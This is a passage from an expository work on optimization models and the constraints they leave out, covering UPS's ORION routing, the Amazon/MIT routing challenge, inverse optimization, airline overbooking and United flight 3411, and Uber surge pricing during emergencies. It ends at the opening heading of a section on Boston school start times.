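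With these soft constraints, nobody had to list the reasons for the base route, because the old routes stood in for unwritten limits, as eating habits did in the Thrifty Food Plan. The team added some rules separately, including penalties for left turns and for zigzagging across busy streets. UPS bought a commercial map and corrected it with GPS data from its vans and the drivers' handheld computers. Preparing one route for ORION took 17 working days at first, partly because of the map corrections, and later took six.

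Some of the old habits were not worth keeping. In October 2007, UPS's vice president of industrial engineering stopped a demonstration ride halfway and asked whether for years "we have been telling our drivers to do the wrong thing". On one round, the driver had visited two neighbourhoods twice each, while ORION's route visited each once and was 30 miles shorter.

Holland and colleagues put the cost of ORION at $295 million and its savings up to December 2015 at $320 million. UPS expected to drive 100 million fewer miles and save $300–400 million a year once all 55,000 of its American drivers were using it. These are the company's figures, although a unit outside the project verified them. They are at least consistent with one another. At 250 working days a year, 100 million miles is about seven miles per driver per day. According to Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers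 Trim Miles, Reduce Costs*, UPS values one mile per driver per day at $50 million a year, which would make the saving about $364 million.

Drivers may not have gained much free time from ORION. INFORMS (2016) quotes a driver who said he used to make 110 stops a day and now makes 115 to 118 in the same time. He was speaking in a video UPS made for an award, and he praised ORION for letting him concentrate on safety and his customers.

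Holland and colleagues concede that ORION misses things a person would easily notice, and that some drivers still outperform it. Transport Topics reports that UPS encourages drivers to keep using their own judgment. A later version of ORION recalculates routes during the day as traffic and orders change.

### The Amazon and MIT routing challenge

In 2021 Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) held a public competition to learn what experienced drivers know. *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes the data, which covered 9,184 routes that Amazon drivers completed in 2018 around Seattle, Los Angeles, Austin, Chicago and Boston. Competitors received 6,112 of these, with the order in which each driver made the stops. Amazon rated the routes as high, medium or low quality, based on productivity, customer satisfaction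 and driver experience. It kept back the other 3,072, all rated high, for the final test.

Competitors' programs had to predict the order of stops that the driver had followed, not find the shortest route. The score, which was zero for a perfect match, combined the difference in the order of stops with a measure that also took travel times into account.

*Just Passing Through*, a web page by Cook, Held and Helsgaun about their contest entry, quotes the organizers' hope that artificial intelligence would outperform "traditional, optimization-driven operations research methods". The contest drew 2,285 participants and 45 final entries. Cook and colleagues won the $100,000 first prize with a fairly traditional optimization program with added constraints that they inferred from the data.

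Amazon divides its delivery areas into zones, and a typical round covered about 20 zones with seven stops in each. The drivers tended to finish one zone before starting the next, but the shortest route often left a zone and came back. Cook and colleagues therefore required each zone's stops to be consecutive, which lengthened the shortest routes by 3.5%.

The program then chose an order for the zones. For each new round, it found a past round from the same depot with many of the same zones, giving more weight to highly rated routes. If the earlier driver had finished zone A before moving on to zone B, the new route had to visit A before B. If the driver had gone back and forth between them, the program added no rule.

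Drivers' routes also followed patterns in the zone codes. On one round the driver visited zones A-2.1D, A-2.2D and A-2.3D, then A-2.3C, A-2.2C and A-2.1C, going up one row and back down the next. Cook and colleagues added constraints that favoured such patterns. Their solver started with a random route and repeatedly replaced three or four of its links, keeping a change only if it shortened the route without increasing the total penalty for broken constraints.

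| Route | Average score (0 is a perfect match) |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.915 |
| Shortest route | 0.070 |
| Shortest route with each zone's stops together | 0.049 |
| Same, with the order of zones from a similar past round | 0.033 |
| Same, with patterns in the zone codes | 0.020 |
| Shortest route that follows the driver's actual order of zones | 0.005 |

These scores are for the 1,107 rounds on which the team developed its method. An earlier version of the program scored 0.0248 in the competition, and the runner-up scored 0.0353.

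The last row is only a benchmark, because nobody knows the driver's order of zones in advance. It shows that the order of zones explains most of the difference between the shortest route and the driver's. Knowledge about parking or access at one address would mostly affect the order of stops within a zone, and the winning program had no rules at that level. Few streets appeared in more than one delivery round, so the data offered little basis for such rules. The organizers' scoring also steered competitors towards large-scale patterns, so a low score is not evidence that local knowledge matters little.

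Cook and colleagues acknowledge that their program may have learned the order of zones from Amazon's own planning process instead of from drivers' choices. Amazon gave its drivers a computed route, which they could adjust, but did not release the computed routes to the competitors.

Their results for time windows show another problem with imitating drivers. Amazon was supposed to deliver to some customers within a set period, but when Cook and colleagues added these periods as constraints, the score worsened from 0.0199 to 0.0215. They calculated that the drivers' own routes missed 647 of these windows, hardly fewer than the 667 to 695 missed by computed routes that ignored them. If that is right, a program can imitate drivers more closely by missing more delivery windows.

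### Inverse optimization

Inverse optimization is the search for an objective or constraints that would make decisions people have already made optimal, or nearly so.

Suppose a driver minimizes travel time plus an unknown penalty of θ minutes for each left turn across traffic. One day the driver takes a 66-minute route with two left turns instead of a 60-minute route with six. Then 66 + 2θ ≤ 60 + 6θ, so θ is at least 1.5. The next day the driver takes a 50-minute route with five left turns instead of a 59-minute route with two. Then 50 + 5θ ≤ 59 + 2θ, so θ is at most 3. Without asking the driver, the company could use these choices to set a penalty of about two minutes per left turn when planning future routes.

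Cook and colleagues worked less formally, looking for patterns and choosing the types of constraint themselves. *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (2023) applies inverse optimization to the Amazon data, and its model would have ranked second in the competition.

The calculation assumes that the driver knew both routes and chose freely between them. If the driver took the longer route out of habit, the company would build that habit into its plans. UPS partly avoided this by treating past routes only as soft constraints while still minimizing cost, so the solver could depart from a habit if following it was too expensive.

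Pressure from the employer is a more serious problem. Suppose a toilet stop would add eight minutes to a round and the driver never takes one. An analyst using inverse optimization would infer that the stop is worth less than eight minutes to the driver, but the driver may want it badly and skip it for fear of losing the job. Shift workers such as Jannette Navarro may keep quiet about their limits for a similar reason.

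### Toilet breaks on Amazon routes

Amazon's drivers have complained about this. Reuters' *Amazon acknowledges issue of drivers urinating in bottles in apology* (2021) reports that the company denied a congressman's claim that its drivers sometimes had to urinate in bottles, then apologized. Amazon admitted that drivers "can and do have trouble finding restrooms", and blamed traffic, rural routes and pandemic closures. It called this an industry-wide problem that it did not yet know how to solve.

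The competition data could not have helped to solve it, because they have no field for breaks. The average round of 8.1 hours consists entirely of 3.6 hours of travel and 4.5 hours of service at the stops. Amazon may have allowed for breaks elsewhere in its planning, but a program cannot use these data to learn when drivers need one. At the average pace of about 18 stops an hour, two ten-minute breaks would take as long as six stops, or 4% of the round.

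Drivers have continued to complain. For *What Trump Delivered for Amazon*, Eidelson (2026) interviewed a dozen drivers who had worked for Amazon's delivery contractors in three states and who described constant surveillance and quotas that reached 30 stops an hour in some urban areas. One said her manager had suggested using a funnel to urinate into a bottle in her van. Amazon said such characterizations were false and did not represent most contractors or their employees.

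Three drivers in Colorado sued Amazon in May 2023 over access to toilets. According to *Cross v. Amazon*, a summary by the legal advocacy group Public Justice, they allege that drivers cannot pause for even a few minutes without risking discipline. They also claim sex discrimination, because women cannot easily urinate in a bottle. The court has not yet tested these claims. In June, Konieczny (2026) reported in *Amazon, Colo. Delivery Drivers Say Wage Suit Can Resume* that both sides had asked the judge to let the case proceed to discovery, the exchange of evidence. In September, Kim (2026) reported in *Amazon Nearly Controls Full Delivery Driver Market, Suit Says* that a new proposed class action in California also alleged that drivers had to urinate in bottles.

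Some of the drivers Eidelson interviewed also said managers told them to follow the software's route exactly, even if it made no sense, to help the algorithm learn. Amazon says drivers do not have to follow its suggested order. But if they do follow it, the records contain only the software's choices, so Amazon cannot learn from them what the drivers know.

Local knowledge that reaches the company is useful only if someone can act on it. During a storm in early 2023, Johnathon Ervin, who owned one of Amazon's contractors in Palmdale, California, sent an Amazon manager videos of closed roads. Ervin says the manager kept repeating that delivery must be attempted. Amazon, which later ended his contract, says its contractors have full control over their operations.

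### Navigation apps in Leonia

Learning from drivers also doesn't help people who live along the route. Leonia, New Jersey, is a mile west of the George Washington Bridge to New York. WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018) reported that navigation apps such as Waze regularly sent thousands of cars a day through the town, which had 18 police officers. The residents were much like the villagers in the haulier's problem, except that no single firm was sending the traffic. Each motorist wanted the fastest way to the bridge, so inverse optimization would have shown only that motorists preferred Leonia's streets.

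In January 2018, Leonia, New Jersey, banned non-residents from 60 of its roads at rush hour. Brazeal (2018) says in *Roads for Residents Only* that the ban calmed traffic. The town's attorney told News 12 New Jersey that the town had never enforced it (*Judge rules Leonia's local road restriction is invalid*), although Brazeal mentions parents who complained of being stopped. Navigation apps may have caused much of the calming, since CBS News reported that they showed the streets as off-limits to non-locals, which in effect added a constraint to their routing models.

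The constraint caused problems for other people. Shops complained of losing customers, and a commuter from nearby Edgewater sued because the ban forced her into the bridge traffic. Later that year a judge struck down the ban because Leonia had not obtained permission from the state's transport department, according to AP's *Judge tosses Leonia's ban on nonresident drivers*. The town also had to tell the app companies that its streets were open again.

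## Airline seat control, overbooking and United flight 3411

An airline sells most of its seats before it knows who else will want one or which ticket-holders will turn up. One model helps it decide how many seats to sell at a discount, and another helps it decide how many tickets to sell beyond the number of seats. The second model's inputs include the cost of turning away a ticket-holder. In April 2017, security officers dragged a passenger off a United Airlines flight after the airline failed to buy back enough seats. Overbooking was not the main fault, though the case is often remembered for it.

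### Littlewood's rule

Revenue management is the practice of limiting how many seats an airline sells at each fare, so as to earn the most from a flight. Discount customers tend to book early and full-fare customers late, so a seat sold cheaply today may be one that somebody would have paid more for next week. In 1972 Littlewood, of the British airline BOAC, proposed a rule for a flight with two fares. The airline should keep a seat for a possible full-fare passenger as long as

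F × P(D ≥ y) > d.

Here F is the full fare, d is the discount fare, D is the number of full-fare passengers who will ask for a seat, and y is the number of seats kept for them.

Suppose the fares are 300 and 100, and full-fare demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 60. The 30th protected seat has a one-in-two chance of selling at the full fare, so it is worth 150 on average, more than the discount fare, and the airline should protect it. The 50th has a one-in-six chance and is worth 50. The 40th is worth 100, the same as the discount fare, so the airline protects 40 seats. The number of discount customers doesn't affect this answer, but the rule assumes that nobody who misses the discount will pay the full fare instead.

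On a plane with 100 seats and plenty of discount customers, protecting 40 seats earns 14,000 on average, compared with 13,000 for protecting 60 and 10,000 for selling every seat at a discount. Protecting 40 is the best policy, but about 13 of those seats fly empty on average, even though discount customers would have paid 100 for each. Overbooking affects people who already have a ticket, whereas these customers have not bought anything yet and can make other plans.

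### What a denied boarding costs

Airlines overbook because some passengers don't show up. If an airline sells x more tickets than it has seats, and Z passengers fail to appear, it will have empty seats when Z is larger than x and too many passengers when Z is smaller. In outline, the model is

minimize f × (average number of empty seats) + k × (average number of passengers denied boarding).

Here f is the fare lost on an empty seat and k is the cost of denying someone boarding. The best number of extra tickets, x, is the one at which the chance of x or fewer no-shows equals f/(f + k). The table assumes f is 100 and the number of no-shows is spread evenly between 0 and 12.

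| Assumed cost of a denied boarding (k) | Extra tickets | Passengers denied boarding per flight | Empty seats per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 100 | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 300 | 3 | 0.4 | 3.4 |
| 1,100 | 1 | 0.04 | 5.0 |

The airline can look up f in its accounts, but k is much harder to estimate. It includes compensation, a hotel room, a seat on a later flight and the loss of the passenger's future business. Harm to the passenger, such as missing a funeral, counts only to the extent that the airline has to pay for it.

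### An auction for the inconvenience

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American airlines, favoured "carefully controlled overbooking" in a 1967 report because it filled empty seats. According to NZ Herald, the board made airlines give each bumped passenger a voucher worth the price of the flight. If an airline had no other costs from bumping, k would equal the fare, as in the second row of the table. Being bumped harms some passengers more than others, so a single amount is too much for a student with a free evening and too little for someone on the way to a funeral.

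Airline staff could not easily tell these passengers apart. FEE, a free-market advocacy group, describes an American Airlines handbook from before auctions. Staff asked for volunteers, and if they found none, they bumped the passengers they thought would suffer least. The handbook also told them never to give a bumped passenger anything in writing that admitted an error.

The economist Julian Simon proposed an auction instead in a two-page note of May 1968, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Julian Simon's "Almost Practical Solution to Airline Overbooking"* (2017). Each passenger would write down the smallest payment they would accept to take a later flight, and the airline would pay the lowest bidders to wait. The airline would no longer have to guess k, because the bids would reveal it. *Economic calculation and transaction costs* treats the auction as an institution for discovering what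 a seat is worth.

Simon needed about a decade to sell the idea. Meanwhile, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader sued Allegheny Airlines after it bumped him from an overbooked flight in 1972. The airline had not told customers that it overbooked. In 1976 the Supreme Court let his misrepresentation claim proceed, so an airline that did not disclose overbooking now risked damages as well as the fixed compensation. Simon eventually persuaded Alfred Kahn, who oversaw airline deregulation under President Carter. Under the federal oversales rule, airlines must now ask for volunteers and may bump other passengers only if too few come forward.

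Most people who give up a seat now do so by agreement. Fortune (2017) reported that United had 16 volunteers in 2016 for every passenger it bumped involuntarily. It bumped 3,765 of its 86.8 million mainline passengers against their will, or 0.43 per 10,000. United's president, Scott Kirby, told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in May 2017 that too many passengers turned up for about 15% of the flights the airline overbooked, and that it found volunteers in 95.6% of those cases. By these figures, about one overbooked flight in 150 ended with an involuntary bumping.

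Simon's supporters claim wider benefits. In a University of Illinois interview about the idea, Heins says that airlines can overbook more heavily, and that the extra profit has lowered fares and paid for better maintenance. The model supports the claim about overbooking, because cheap volunteers lower k, which raises the best number of extra tickets. The auction's effect on fares and maintenance is harder to establish, because both depend on many other things.

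### United Express flight 3411

The flight was due to leave Chicago O'Hare for Louisville at 5:40 p.m. on Sunday 9 April 2017, on a plane with 70 seats. *United Shares Comprehensive Timeline of UA3411* (Klint, 2017) reproduces the account in United's report. Before boarding, the flight was overbooked by one passenger and nobody volunteered to wait. Everyone boarded except one customer without a seat assignment, whom United turned away, compensated and booked on another flight.

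Four crew members then needed seats because a mechanical fault had delayed their own flight to Louisville, where they were due to work an early flight to Newark the next morning. United feared it would have to cancel at least one flight on Monday, disrupting the plans of more than 100 customers, so it booked the crew onto flight 3411.

Agents offered the seated passengers an $800 travel credit, meals and a hotel room, but nobody accepted. An automated procedure then chose four people to leave. According to Federal News Network's *How United selects passengers for involuntary bumping* (2017), the procedure started with anyone who had no seat assignment, then took those who had paid the lowest fares, with ties settled by check-in time. It exempted unaccompanied minors and passengers with disabilities, and normally customers with frequent-flyer status. These criteria protected United's most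 valuable customers but left out how much a day's delay would harm each passenger.

One couple left when the supervisor asked them to. The next two people on the list were David Dao, a 69-year-old doctor, and his wife. Dao refused, and the supervisor warned him that United would call the authorities. Another passenger then offered to leave for $1,000, but United needed two volunteers to let both Daos stay. Others said they would go only if United guaranteed they would reach Louisville that night, which it could not do. Officers from the Chicago Department of Aviation pulled Dao from his seat while the supervisor was off the plane trying to phone a manager. Dao ran back on board, and the officers removed him again. He went to hospital, and the flight left without the couple.

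United's chief executive, Oscar Munoz (2017), called Dao's treatment "shameful" in a letter to senators, but the U.S. Department of Transportation (2017) investigated and found no violation serious enough to warrant enforcement action. It found that United had used non-discriminatory criteria to choose the five passengers it bumped that evening. It also found that United had at first paid one of them too little and had not given the Daos written notice of their rights. Because witnesses contradicted one another, the department could not determine whether United had offered to let one of the Daos stay after the late volunteer came forward.

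### Which limit was missing

Ordinary overselling did not cause the removal. ABC7 Chicago's *United Airlines Doctor Video* states in a note that the flight was not overbooked, while United's report says it was overbooked by one passenger. United had dealt with any extra passenger at the gate before it sought four occupied seats for its own staff. The staff would have needed those seats even if United had never sold an extra ticket. Southwest, which told the House hearing that it would stop overbooking, still expected occasional seat shortages, such as when it had to replace a 175-seat aircraft with a 143-seat one.

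United's plans contained a firm limit that protected the crew, the federal rule on rest. Leff explains in *United Reveals Play By Play Of Passenger Removal Incident to Congress* that the crew's original flight eventually left close to midnight. If they had taken it, the rule would have delayed the Monday morning flight. Jannette Navarro, the Starbucks barista with five hours between shifts, had no such protection. United also had no similar rule for passengers who had already sat down. Munoz confirmed at the House hearing that removing them was an internal policy that did not appear in the contract with passengers.

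An auction with no cap on the offer might have freed all four seats. Suppose the four passengers most willing to wait would have accepted $1,000, $1,200, $1,500 and $2,000. An offer that stops at $1,000 frees only one seat. Paying all four passengers $2,000 costs $8,000, or at most $80 for each of the 100 or more customers whose Monday flights were at risk. The real passengers also cared about when they would arrive, so United might have needed to offer a better alternative flight as well as more money.

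However, an airline has little reason to let the price rise if it can force people off for less. Federal rules then set compensation for passengers bumped involuntarily at no more than $1,350. Representative Rob Woodall told the hearing that he assumed this amount was meant as a floor, but that it had become a ceiling in practice. An airline that considered only its immediate cash costs would never pay a volunteer more than that. Like the haulier's penalty for extra village trips, the compensation changes the plan only if it is large enough.

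A ban on removing seated passengers takes away the cheaper option, so the airline must either raise its offer until enough people accept or leave the crew behind and accept the delay. The ban was therefore the more important missing constraint, and an auction with no limit on offers makes it cheaper to satisfy. If the airline had followed the ban but stopped its offers at $1,000, Dao would have kept his seat, but the Monday passengers' flight would probably have been late or cancelled.

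Chicago's aviation department also had a rule limiting force, which the officers broke. Its commissioner, Ginger Evans, testified at a May 2017 hearing that the department allowed force only when absolutely necessary for safety (Senate Commerce Committee, *Questions, Answers, and Perspectives on the Current State of Airline Travel*, 2018). A rule against calling officers over a seat would have kept them off the plane.

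United's staff could also do little to correct the plan. They could see that nobody wanted to leave, but Munoz (2017) admitted in *Testimony before the House Transportation & Infrastructure Committee* that they lacked the authority to do what was right for customers.

### New limits after 2017

United announced ten changes within three weeks of the incident. It would no longer make seated passengers give up their places, or call law enforcement to remove them, unless safety or security was at risk. Crew members would have to book at least 60 minutes before departure unless the flight had open seats. Agents could offer volunteers up to $10,000, and a new team would look for other ways to get passengers to their destinations, including other airlines and ground transport. Munoz also promised a system for passengers to state at check-in what they would accept to take a later flight, similar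 to Simon's sealed bids of 1968.

Four volunteers at the new limit of $10,000 each would cost United $40,000. Even that limit could be too low if the passengers on a small plane all had urgent plans. United had also barred itself from removing them, so it would then have to find another way to move its crew.

Congress extended the bar to other airlines in the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018. Once a gate agent has accepted a passenger's boarding pass, the airline may not remove that passenger involuntarily, except for reasons such as safety. The Act also told the Department of Transportation to make clear that its compensation amounts are minimums. The department added both provisions to its oversales rule in 2021. Airlines can still bump passengers at the gate, before they have taken their seats.

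Lawmakers could have banned overbooking instead, but that would not have helped Dao and would have disadvantaged other travellers. Kirby told the House hearing that United also uses overbooking to place people from cancelled flights on planes that are already full. Southwest could give up overbooking more easily because its no-show rate had fallen considerably and a new reservation system would improve its forecasts. Southwest expected denied boardings, then about one in every 10,000 passengers, to fall by 80%.

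Most airlines continued to overbook. econlife's *Overbooking Solutions* (2022) reports that only 4,979 passengers gave up their seats on overbooked flights in the last quarter of 2020, when few people were flying. By August 2022 the figure was back to 72,972, close to normal.

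## Surge pricing during emergencies

Uber, the ride-hailing company, automatically raises its fares when people want more rides than nearby drivers can provide, a practice it calls surge pricing. A surge can begin before anyone at Uber knows the reason for it. In July 2014, Uber agreed to cap its fares during emergencies in New York. That December, fares in central Sydney reportedly rose to four times the normal level while a gunman held hostages in a café.

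### How the multiplier works

Hall, Kendrick and Nosko, in *The Effects of Uber’s Surge Pricing*, describe the basic method. When cars are scarce, the algorithm multiplies the standard fare by a single number, and riders must accept the higher fare before the app sends their request to drivers. Some riders then decide to wait or travel another way, and some drivers decide that the trip is worth making. In outline, the model is

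minimize m subject to S(m) ≥ R(m), m ≥ 1.

Here m is the multiplier, R is the number of people who request a ride at that multiplier, and S is the number of rides that drivers can provide.

Suppose that 300 people leaving a concert want a ride at the normal fare, and nearby drivers can provide 100 rides. Each increase of 1 in the fare multiplier deters 60 riders and attracts enough drivers for another 40 rides. At a multiplier of 3, 180 people still want a ride, and the drivers can carry all of them.

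Now suppose that 300 people in the same streets are running from an attack. The algorithm receives the same counts of riders and cars, so it cannot distinguish between the two crowds. But people who urgently need to leave are less likely to give up because of the price, and fewer drivers will want to come, so the model ends up charging more. If each increase of 1 in the multiplier puts off only 20 riders and attracts only 20 more rides, the multiplier has to reach 6 before there are enough rides for everyone still willing to pay, and drivers then carry 200 people.

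### The Sydney siege

On 15 December 2014, people hurried to leave Sydney's central business district as police surrounded a café. CNNMoney (2014) reported that Uber was charging four times its normal fares. According to KQED, the app briefly showed a minimum fare of 100 Australian dollars (US$82), with a cheerful note that demand was off the charts. Uber's Sydney office tweeted that everyone was concerned about the events, and that fares had increased to bring more drivers into the area.

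The algorithm had started the surge, but the tweet shows that Uber's staff knew about the siege and at first defended the fares. According to The Conversation, Uber had promised to cap prices in emergencies after it was criticized for doubling fares during Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but it did not apply that policy in Sydney. Within an hour of its first message, Uber backed down and offered free rides and refunds.

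Eight days later, Curran (2014) wrote in *An Apology*, a post on Uber's website, that not stopping the surge immediately was "the wrong decision". Uber said that in the end no rider had paid to leave the district that Monday, and that it had refunded all the higher fares from earlier in the day. It also promised to work on a standard global policy for disasters.

### New York's cap

Uber made the agreement with New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, in July 2014. Fox Business' *Car Service Uber, New York AG Reach Deal on Emergency Pricing* reports that it was to last three years and applied a state price-gouging law from the late 1970s, when heating oil prices were rising. Uber also agreed to announce a national policy, which would not have covered Sydney.

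City A.M.'s *Uber surge pricing curbed by New York attorney general* explains that the cap comes from the range of prices Uber charged in the previous 60 days, excluding the three highest prices charged on different days. If the highest multipliers on the four most expensive days were 4.0, 3.5, 3.1 and 2.6, the cap would be 2.6. The exclusion stops a single extreme night, such as New Year's Eve, from setting the limit for an emergency in January, but two generally expensive months would still raise it.

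The cap applies only during an "abnormal disruption" of the market, such as freak weather, a power shortage, a strike, civil disorder or an emergency. Counts of riders and cars don't show whether a disruption has begun, so someone has to decide. This is fairly easy when a storm is forecast. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber, learning from Sandy, caps surge pricing during blizzard*, Uber capped New York fares at 2.8 times the normal level before a blizzard in January 2015 and planned to give some of the proceeds to the American Red Cross.

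Bombings come without such warning. In September 2016, while the agreement was in force, one injured dozens of people in Manhattan's Chelsea neighbourhood. Roberts (2016) reports in *Uber Slammed for Surge Prices After New York City Bombing* that Uber's fares nearly doubled before the company removed the increase, which it said it did almost immediately after learning of the explosion. If the cap was still close to 2.8, the nearly doubled fares were within it, so Uber's decision to suspend the surge would have protected riders more than the formula did.

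### How fast a person had to act

There is a more precise record for the attack at London Bridge on 3 June 2017. The times below come from CNNMoney's *Uber criticized for surge pricing after London terror attack* (2017) and the fact-checking site Snopes. According to Snopes, the surge starts automatically, but staff can switch it off by hand.

| Time | Event | Minutes since the first emergency call |
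|---|---|---|
| 10:08 p.m. | First emergency calls | 0 |
| By 10:16 p.m. | Police have shot the three attackers dead | 8 |
| 10:28 p.m. | Police post a first advisory on Twitter | 20 |
| 10:37 p.m. | Ambulance officers warn people to avoid the area | 29 |
| 10:50 p.m. | Uber suspends the surge near the attack | 42 |
| 11:40 p.m. | Uber extends this to all of central London | 92 |

Uber acted 22 minutes after the first police tweet, which is fairly quick given that it had to learn of the attack and work out which streets it affected. It also made rides from the area free and issued refunds the next day. But the refunds helped only people who had accepted the fare. Anyone who couldn't afford the surge price, which one Londoner reported as 2.1 times the normal price, had to find another way home.

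Later cases suggest that the difficulty was still detecting emergencies. By April 2022, Uber had a security centre that watched for emergencies around the clock and a policy of capping fares immediately. Fares still spiked after a gunman attacked a Brooklyn subway station that month (Davalos, 2022, *Uber and Lyft halt surge pricing after New York City shooting*). Uber then turned off surge pricing nearby, capped prices across the city and promised refunds.

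When Sydney's trains stopped on 8 March 2023, the surge ran for about an hour before Uber capped it. The New Daily (2023) quotes a stranded passenger whose usual $20 fare had become $216. Uber said that the state's transport agency had alerted it to earlier disruptions but not to this one. Later that year, the agency and Uber set up a direct line between the agency's incident centre and Uber's security centre, according to the NSW Government's *The Minns Labor Government and Uber reach Australian first agreement*. Dettre and Costin report in *Aust-first deal limits Uber charges in train meltdowns* that Uber also agreed to limit surge pricing during major disruptions until other public transport is in place and demand falls. The direct line addresses the cause of the delay in capping the surge, at least for failures that the agency notices first.

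### The economists' case for surge pricing

Suspending surge pricing could leave people stranded if higher fares bring out more drivers. Olin Business School's *Research finds Uber’s surge pricing benefits customers and drivers* (2017) describes a mathematical model by Gérard Cachon, Kaitlin Daniels and Ruben Lobel in which riders can gain from surge pricing when taxis cannot meet peak demand. For example, someone willing to pay extra on New Year's Eve benefits if the higher fare gets them a car they could not otherwise find.

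Hall, Kendrick and Nosko offer evidence from two nights in New York. Hall and Kendrick worked for Uber, while Nosko was an academic who had access to Uber's data but received no pay from the company. On 21 March 2015, after a sold-out Ariana Grande concert at Madison Square Garden, up to four times the usual number of people opened the app. The surge multiplier reached 1.8, and the number of drivers in the area rose to as much as double its earlier level. Riders waited 2.6 minutes on average, and the share of requests that ended in a completed trip did not fall.

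The other night was New Year's Eve, when a technical fault switched off surge pricing across the city from 1:24 to 1:50 a.m. The multiplier dropped from 2.7 to 1, waits rose to eight minutes, and far more requests went unmet. Sources disagree about how many. Hall and colleagues give 25% in their abstract, but Business Insider read their chart as showing that drivers fulfilled fewer than 20% of requests. The second reading better fits the paper's statement that most riders were left without a ride.

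The outage is good evidence that fares ration demand, because it was an accident and did not depend on how many people wanted rides. It is weaker evidence about drivers, because the same fault stopped Uber from collecting data on them, and Hall and colleagues could say only that their number "likely dwindled". They had chosen the concert because drivers could predict it, as they could New Year's Eve, and they acknowledge that drivers might have come anyway because they knew when it would end. Neither night involved danger or closed roads, so neither is much evidence of how many drivers would go towards a siege for four times the fare.

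### Snow shovels and ability to pay

Most people think it is wrong to raise prices just because demand has jumped. *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986) reports telephone surveys of Toronto and Vancouver residents. One question described a hardware store that raised the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm, and 82% of the 107 respondents called this unfair.

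The respondents accepted some price increases. When a grocer's wholesale cost for lettuce rose by 30 cents a head, 79% accepted a 30-cent increase in the shop. The researchers argued that customers feel entitled to the usual price and will accept a higher one if the firm is protecting its usual profit, but not if it is exploiting a shortage. The use of the money also mattered. When a shop planned to auction its last Cabbage Patch doll before Christmas, 26% accepted the plan, but when the proceeds were to go to UNICEF, 21% objected.

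Uber's first message in Sydney can be read as an attempt to turn the shovel case, where a seller takes advantage of high demand, into the lettuce case, where a seller passes on a higher cost. It presented the higher fare as the cost of bringing in drivers. That defence depends on how much of the money drivers receive. Hall and colleagues say that most of the increase went to drivers in 2015. More recent figures, which cover ordinary fares, are less reassuring. *Uber and Lyft Got Pricier Last Year* (Shibu, 2026) reports an analysis by the data company Gridwise, which found that fares on the two services rose by 9.6% in 2025 while drivers' gross pay per trip rose by 3.6%. Uber disputes the findings and says its share of fares has stayed flat or fallen slightly.

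Kahneman and colleagues described public opinion without claiming it was right. A better argument against surge pricing in an evacuation is that it can give cars to people who need them less. Hall and colleagues say it gives rides to those who value them most, which they infer from willingness to pay. Suppose a lawyer who could easily walk home will pay $150 to leave, and a cleaner with an injured knee can pay only $30. At a fare of $100, the lawyer gets the car. The cleaner also gets no compensation, unlike passengers who wait under Julian Simon's auction for overbooked flights.

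At a normal fare, the car would go to whoever requested it first, so the cleaner would have a chance of getting it but still no guarantee. Sending cars to the people most in need would require information about injuries, age or distance from the danger, which a fare does not provide.

### Whether a cap keeps drivers away

In the invented evacuation, a cap does reduce supply. The table compares four cases, each starting with 300 people and 100 available rides.

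| Case | Multiplier for riders | People who want a ride | Rides provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 6 | 200 | 200 |
| Cap of 2 | 2 | 280 | 120 |
| Cap of 2, with drivers paid as if the multiplier were 6 | 2 | 280 | 200 |
| No cap, but closed roads keep extra drivers out | 11 | 100 | 100 |

With a cap of 2, drivers carry 80 fewer people than they would at the uncapped fare, which is serious if those people are in danger. But if the police have closed the roads, even a multiplier of 11 brings no extra cars, and a cap changes only who gets a ride and what they pay. Drivers tend to move towards higher fares when the app shows them. The most important unknown here is how strongly they would respond near an attack, which can't be determined from the two New York nights.

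The third case avoids the trade-off by separating what riders pay from what drivers earn. Riders would pay the standard $20 fare, and the company would add $80 for each of the 200 rides, a total of $16,000. Uber's free rides in Sydney worked similarly, assuming it still paid the drivers. A subsidy would be much more expensive during a citywide rail failure lasting days, which may be why New South Wales settled for a limited surge. Its transport minister, Jo Haylen, said some increase would remain to attract drivers.

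Uber could also require a person to approve high fares, instead of relying on someone to stop them. For example, the software could cap surge multipliers at 2 unless staff had approved a higher limit for a scheduled event. The concert fares, which peaked at 1.8, would not have changed, and staff could have approved the 2.7 of New Year's Eve in advance. The drawback is that some people would wait longer for a car during ordinary surprises, such as a sudden downpour. But after an attack, the cap would already be in place when the first emergency call came in.

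### Price-gouging rules and personalized fares

Price-gouging rules such as New York's limit how far a price can rise above its normal level. The New South Wales agreement has a similar purpose. Countryman reports that Uber and the state's transport agency both confirmed its cap was in place for two days in January 2025, when a rail dispute and storms cancelled trains and fares doubled. Such limits assume that each trip has one normal fare.

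In 2026, Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* found that Uber and its American rival Lyft charged people very different prices for the same rides. BGR's *Uber And Lyft Surge Pricing Is Affecting Some Users More* summarizes the tests, in which volunteers in 17 states compared quotes. Across 30 routes, the median gap between the highest and lowest groups of prices was 42.4%. The companies deny using personal data to set prices, and the gap alone does not show why the quotes differed.

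Differences between the fares quoted for the same route weaken an emergency cap, whatever their cause. One volunteer in Florida received a quote of $89.05, and a minute later another received a quote of $65.95 for the same route. If a cap allowed each fare to double, the first rider could pay up to $178.10, which is 2.7 times the lower quote, and the second up to $131.90. A regulator could give both riders the same limit by setting the cap in dollars for each route, or by calculating it from the lowest fare offered.

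Fares based on personal data would also raise a more basic objection in an emergency, because a phone's location could reveal that its owner is trying to leave the scene. Kahneman and colleagues asked about a landlord who raised the rent an extra $40 a month after learning that the tenant had taken a job nearby and was unlikely to move. Of 157 respondents, 91% called the increase unfair, a larger share than had objected to the higher price for snow shovels.

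## Boston's school start times in 2017

In December 2017, Boston's school district published new start times for most of its schools, which it had chosen with an optimization model. The plan would have let most teenagers start later and saved an estimated $12 million or more a year. But start times are hard to change because families arrange work and childcare around them for years. Parents protested, and the district shelved the plan within weeks.

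### Why start times affect the cost of buses

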